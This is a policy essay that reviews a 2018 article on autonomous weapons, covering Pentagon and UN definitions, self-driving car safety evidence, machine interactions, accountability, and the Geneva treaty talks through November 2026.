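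Tan, writing for the legal website Just Security in July, wants the Pentagon to keep its definitions but make them more precise. Tan's main proposals are that the Pentagon explain how its terms apply to current weapons, including how tightly an operator must define a specific target group, and how the definitions treat AI that plans operations and proposes actions to commanders. CSIS would go further and treat the software that selects targets as a weapon system, while Horowitz and Kahn say that decision-support systems are not weapons.

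States have moved towards the Pentagon's approach. On 4 September 2026, the UN expert group agreed to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", with loss of life as the result. Like the Pentagon's definition, this doesn't require any judgement about which target matters. Phalanx could meet the condition about loss of life because, although it mostly exists to shoot down missiles, it can also fire at crewed aircraft. Aurel Sari warns in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the text could also cover distant sensors and software that merely might feed into an attack. Horowitz and Kahn note that the group has still not agreed on a definition.

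The Pentagon's own terms are due for revision. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The memorandum defines eleven terms, including "steerability" and "robustness", but not "autonomous weapon". A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he was concerned about a rapid update, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. Breaking Defense cited a veteran of Pentagon policy debates who thought three months was enough for modest changes but not for an overhaul.

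The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 definitions still seem to be in force.

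## Do the article's arguments for and against limits hold up?

Atherton devotes one question to the case for autonomous weapons and two to the case against. Some of these arguments are predictions about how often machines will make mistakes, which evidence can test, while others would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

### Would a machine make fewer mistakes?

Tony Cerri, the former Army data specialist, makes the case for autonomy in Atherton's article. He imagines a battle in a city against an enemy who uses civilians as human shields. He says a soldier walking down the street can't deal with every situation and is "going to make a mistake". He argues that a robot would look at far more data within milliseconds and find the right moment and weapon to limit harm to bystanders.

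Cerri gives no error rate for soldiers or robots, so Atherton turns to self-driving cars, whose supporters make the same argument. Atherton replies that both arguments leave out "emergent behaviors", which arise because machines interpret the world differently from people, and gives two fatal crashes as examples. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in Florida and killed the car's owner, and in March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona.

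The Uber crash is a poor example of emergent behaviour, because an engineer could have found the fault behind it by reading the design. The car's radar detected the woman about 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019), but the designers had made no allowance for jaywalkers. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the software could classify something as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, so it kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

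The Uber car also had a person behind the wheel whose job was to watch the road. She was looking towards her phone until about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gave her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing one. The Tesla's owner was supposed to be watching too, since Autopilot only assists a driver. Atherton uses the two crashes as evidence about machines, but they are at least as good evidence about the people supervising them. A weapon with a human on the loop depends on someone staying alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong.

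Much better evidence on cars now exists. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, and by the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about three where human drivers would have had 58.

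Waymo produced these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and anyone can download the data. Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review, but that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The cars have not yet driven far enough to show a difference in deaths alone.

A good average can also hide a particular fault. On 9 November the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the regulator is examining whether a 2025 software recall stopped the vehicles from driving past school buses with their stop signs out.

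Still, supporters of self-driving cars have largely won this argument, at least for city streets. Atherton's doubts were reasonable in 2018, when nobody had figures like these, but two deaths were too few to show how the cars compare with human drivers.

### Why the road results may not carry over

Unlike other road users, who mostly want to avoid a collision, an enemy wants the machine to fail and will try decoys, civilian clothes or, as in Cerri's own example, human shields. Once a trick works, the enemy will repeat it, so the error rate an army measured last month may be a poor predictor of the rate in the next battle.

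A car also has an easier task, because it has to avoid everybody, whoever they are. A weapon has to distinguish fighters from civilians, and fighters who are still dangerous from those who are wounded or surrendering.

Waymo's cars can contact a person for help in unusual situations, which a weapon couldn't do if the enemy jammed its radio link. Waymo's figures also come from cities with hardly any snow, while Atherton's border patrols meet on a snowy day. And we can compare Waymo's cars with human drivers only because police and regulators count crashes. Nobody keeps a reliable count of the people soldiers shoot by mistake, so it would be hard to show that a robot had done better.

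The comparison does help Cerri in one way. A robot can hold its fire when it can't identify a target, just as a car can brake when it can't identify what is ahead. A soldier who waits may die, but an army can accept the loss of a robot, so it could program the robot to wait longer.

Michael Horowitz makes a more modest claim than Cerri. When Schneider suggested the comparison with Waymo, Horowitz replied that a weapon that hits a specific target more reliably than "the 18-year-old on their fifth cigarette" seems like a better weapon. He said the ethical arguments against it are then "not that persuasive", as long as a person remains responsible. An army can test a weapon's accuracy on a range, but Cerri's robot would also have to judge when an attack is worth the risk to bystanders, which is much harder to test.

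### When two machines meet

Atherton's warning that machines could interact in ways nobody planned is a better argument. In 2011, for example, two sellers' pricing software drove the price of a $70 biology textbook up to $23 million on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out how it happened by checking the prices every day, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

Once a day, the first seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's. A few hours later, the second seller's software set its own price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

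0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

so they rose by about 27 percent a day and doubled roughly every three days. Starting from $135, the second seller's price would pass $23 million in 51 rounds, or about seven weeks.

Both rules made some sense. The first seller wanted to charge slightly less than the competition. Eisen guesses that the second seller didn't have the book and needed a margin to buy the first seller's copy if anyone ordered it. Neither program malfunctioned. If the first seller had undercut the other by more than about 21 percent, the same software would have pushed the prices down. The outcome depended on the product of two numbers, one from each seller, so neither seller could have predicted it by testing only their own software.

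Armies would have the same problem. Horowitz is not very worried about a rogue American drone swarm, because militaries are cautious, test their weapons and have strong reasons to want reliable ones. But an army can't test its robots against enemy software it has never seen. Atherton concludes that countries with such robots will need "close cooperative measures". That sounds difficult between rivals, though they might not have to share any code. If Estonia and Russia agreed that border robots would never return fire without a person's approval, a stumble could not set off both machines.

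The book's price spiral is an imperfect model of a battle. The prices could climb forever because neither seller had set a limit, whereas weapons run out of ammunition. But the sellers had plenty of time to notice, and the day after the peak, the first seller's price was back at $106.23 and nobody had lost anything. Atherton's border shooting, by contrast, is over in seconds and can't be undone.

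### Judgement and accountability

Mary Wareham demands human control, and Atherton attributes the reasons for it to critics in general. These critics say only a human can tell enemies from civilians, keep a sense of proportion and be accountable for the result.

The claim that machines will not be able to tell enemies from civilians is a prediction, and it could prove false as machines improve. It also overestimates how well people make this distinction. Klare (2018), in *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’*, writes that humans have an innate capacity to make such distinctions in a split second, but the crew of the Vincennes had several minutes and still shot down an airliner. Proportionality is harder to automate because it means weighing civilian lives against military gain, and people disagree about the right answer even when they have all the facts.

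Accountability doesn't depend on how good the weapon is. Horowitz's solution is to hold whoever activates it responsible for what goes wrong. This works if a commander sends a weapon into a crowded market, but less well if the commander had good reason to trust the weapon and it failed in a way nobody foresaw. Punishing the commander would then seem unfair, and the fault might lie with a programmer or manufacturer.

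The Uber crash suggests that investigators can work out who was responsible when they have good records. They knew to within a hundredth of a second when the operator had turned the wheel, because the car had logged it. A loitering munition blows itself up, along with any record it hasn't transmitted, and the wreckage may be behind enemy lines. An army that wants to hold people accountable would have to design its weapons so that their records survive.

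### Wars without moral choices

The military ethicist Pauline Shanks Kaurin raises a different concern. She tells Atherton that people justify or condemn acts of war because human beings make the decisions, which can be moral or immoral. If a conflict is "literally machines against machines", she suggests, it seems to be something else.

Cerri can't answer this by citing a lower error rate, because her point would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong person. But her example is an odd one for the article, since the dispute is mostly about machines that kill people, and a battle in which machines destroy only other machines might be the least objectionable use of autonomous weapons. Her concern is strongest when the decision to launch was so general, or made so long ago, that nobody can be said to have chosen the particular deaths, and testing the weapon can't establish when that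 is true.

### The open letter and Google's pledge

The 2015 open letter is about who will get the weapons. Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Stephen Hawking and more than 1,000 researchers warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs" of the future, suited to assassinations, subduing populations and killing members of a particular ethnic group. This argument works against Cerri's, because a weapon that reliably finds the right person is also more useful to someone who wants to murder people of one ethnicity.

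Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Breaking Defense for *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’* that once a national military has developed cheap swarming drones, the technology could spread to terrorists and ruthless regimes, who could use it for mass slaughter. He accepts that some classes, such as undersea weapons and fighter aircraft, don't pose this risk. A treaty wouldn't bind terrorists, but it might stop states from developing and mass-producing the drones. This seems the best argument for a ban, although it supports banning only small weapons that hunt people, not everything the Pentagon calls autonomous.

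Atherton follows the letter with Google's pledge of June 2018 not to develop weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Several of Google's senior AI researchers had signed the letter. Atherton calls the pledge "an outright refusal", which was accurate at the time, but a company can easily withdraw its own pledge, and Google removed this one from its AI principles in February 2025. Wareham made a similar point about American policy in 2019, when she told Breaking Defense that only new international law would be enough.

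### Could a ban cost lives?

Robert Work was calm about this in Atherton's article, but at a conference in 2019 he angrily called the Campaign's position "terribly unethical" and then immoral. He argued that the weapon the Campaign wants to ban, one that works unsupervised and picks its own targets, doesn't exist, may not be feasible and wouldn't interest any Western army. He thought the ban was worded so broadly that it would also prohibit AI that helps analysts, artillery crews and pilots hit the right target. In his view, soldiers and civilians would then die for the sake of preventing something that might never happen.

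The charge depends entirely on the claim about wording. By Work's own account, a ban on only the unsupervised weapon would have no downside. Wareham replied that the treaty would require meaningful human control over the use of force. A pilot who uses AI to find a target and then decides whether to attack would presumably still have that control. But Work's worry has some basis, because "meaningful human control" is vague and a strict reading might prohibit Phalanx.

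Work also gives no estimate of the lives at stake. Waymo makes a similar argument against waiting for perfect self-driving cars, citing a RAND study which found that deploying slightly safer cars early would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo can support this with crash data, while Work asks his audience to assume the benefit. Russell thought it unreasonable to call people immoral for estimating the risks differently. He said Work should propose treaty language that allows the uses he likes and still prevents weapons of mass destruction, which would have been a more useful reply.

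### The software that advises commanders

In the same speech, Work said the greater danger was software that tells people when to fire. He imagined an AI system in a Chinese command centre concluding that the Americans were about to attack and recommending a pre-emptive strike. He said an AI that could launch nuclear weapons when certain conditions were met would be "much, much, much more alarming" than any individual weapon.

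Horowitz reached much the same view this year, with less dramatic examples. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System gathers intelligence on a dashboard for senior commanders and may generate increasingly specific recommendations. Horowitz worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust an algorithm more than its reliability justifies. Soldiers in the field have training and procedures to guard against it, but these don't necessarily apply to senior leaders, whose mistakes can do far more damage.

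Atherton doesn't discuss the risk that people will trust software too much, which is a serious gap. The article treats a human decision as the safeguard, but a person who approves whatever the software recommends provides little protection. This risk also complicates Work's argument that AI targeting aids should be protected from a ban because they save lives. A pilot or artillery officer can make the same mistake as a general, although the consequences are smaller.

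A greater danger elsewhere doesn't justify leaving autonomous weapons unregulated. If anything, it suggests rules on human control should cover the advice as well as the weapon. The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, seems to have moved in that direction. In November 2026 its director, Nicole van Rooijen, complained about "AI in the targeting cycle" as well as weapons.

### The talks in Geneva

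Atherton gives a hopeful account of the diplomacy. In August 2018, a UN working group set down principles, the main one being that humans are responsible for a weapon throughout its life cycle. Atherton adds that this principle could make arms manufacturers liable in new ways. A formal report was due in November, the month the article appeared.

Klare's report, published in Arms Control Today a month before the article, describes the same August meeting as a failure. About two dozen countries, including Austria, Brazil and China, wanted a legally binding prohibition. France and Germany led a group that preferred a political declaration on human control. The United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea rejected both. An American legal adviser told the meeting it was "premature" to negotiate any such instrument. Because the meeting worked by consensus, it could only recommend more talks.

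The two accounts are compatible, since a group can agree on principles and still fail to agree on rules. But Atherton doesn't give any state's position on a ban. The article mentions that Russia, China and the United States are developing these weapons, but not that two of the three were blocking limits on them. China's position was also less clear than Klare's list suggests. According to Breaking Defense, China supported a ban on using the weapons but reserved the right to develop and build them.

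The talks then moved slowly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) covers the later stages. In 2023 states told the expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair began circulating drafts in 2024. By September 2025, 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of the drafts, and a year later more than 70 were. The group agreed on a non-binding text in early September 2026, which The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called a breakthrough.

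The treaty's members then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with it. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), and the talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The 128 member states agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The conference's president told the news agency AFP that some states had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

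About 100 countries wanted binding rules, far more than the two dozen that wanted a prohibition in 2018, although binding rules could be much weaker than a prohibition. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and the agreement leaves the question open. One diplomat from a country in favour of new laws called the outcome "disappointing" but said it "could have been much worse". Some observers and former military officials think states should be prepared to consider a process outside the UN framework, where a single country couldn't block it, but the countries that make many of the weapons might then stay out.

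### "A lot of time"

The article ends with Work, who says that America may one day face an opponent less worried about "delegating lethal authority to a machine". He expects this only in the distant future and sees "a lot of time" to prepare for it.

Work's forecast was about armies letting machines decide to kill, and that has come much closer, though he can still say that the weapon, as he narrowly defines it, hasn't arrived. Less than six years after the article, drones reportedly picked out and killed people near Bakhmut, and Russia has a drone that may go further. Work also expected the pressure to come from a less scrupulous opponent, but the drones at Bakhmut belonged to Ukraine, an American partner that turned to autonomy because of jamming and a shortage of people.

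Work said there was a lot of time to think and to act. In the eight years since, states have mostly been agreeing on what to discuss. If they keep to the new schedule, they will have a text in late 2028, ten years after the article, and if it is a treaty, governments would still have to ratify it. Just before the Geneva meeting, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to rapidly advancing technology. Human Rights Watch has campaigned for a treaty for years and would probably say this anyway, but its argument about time is now stronger than Work's.
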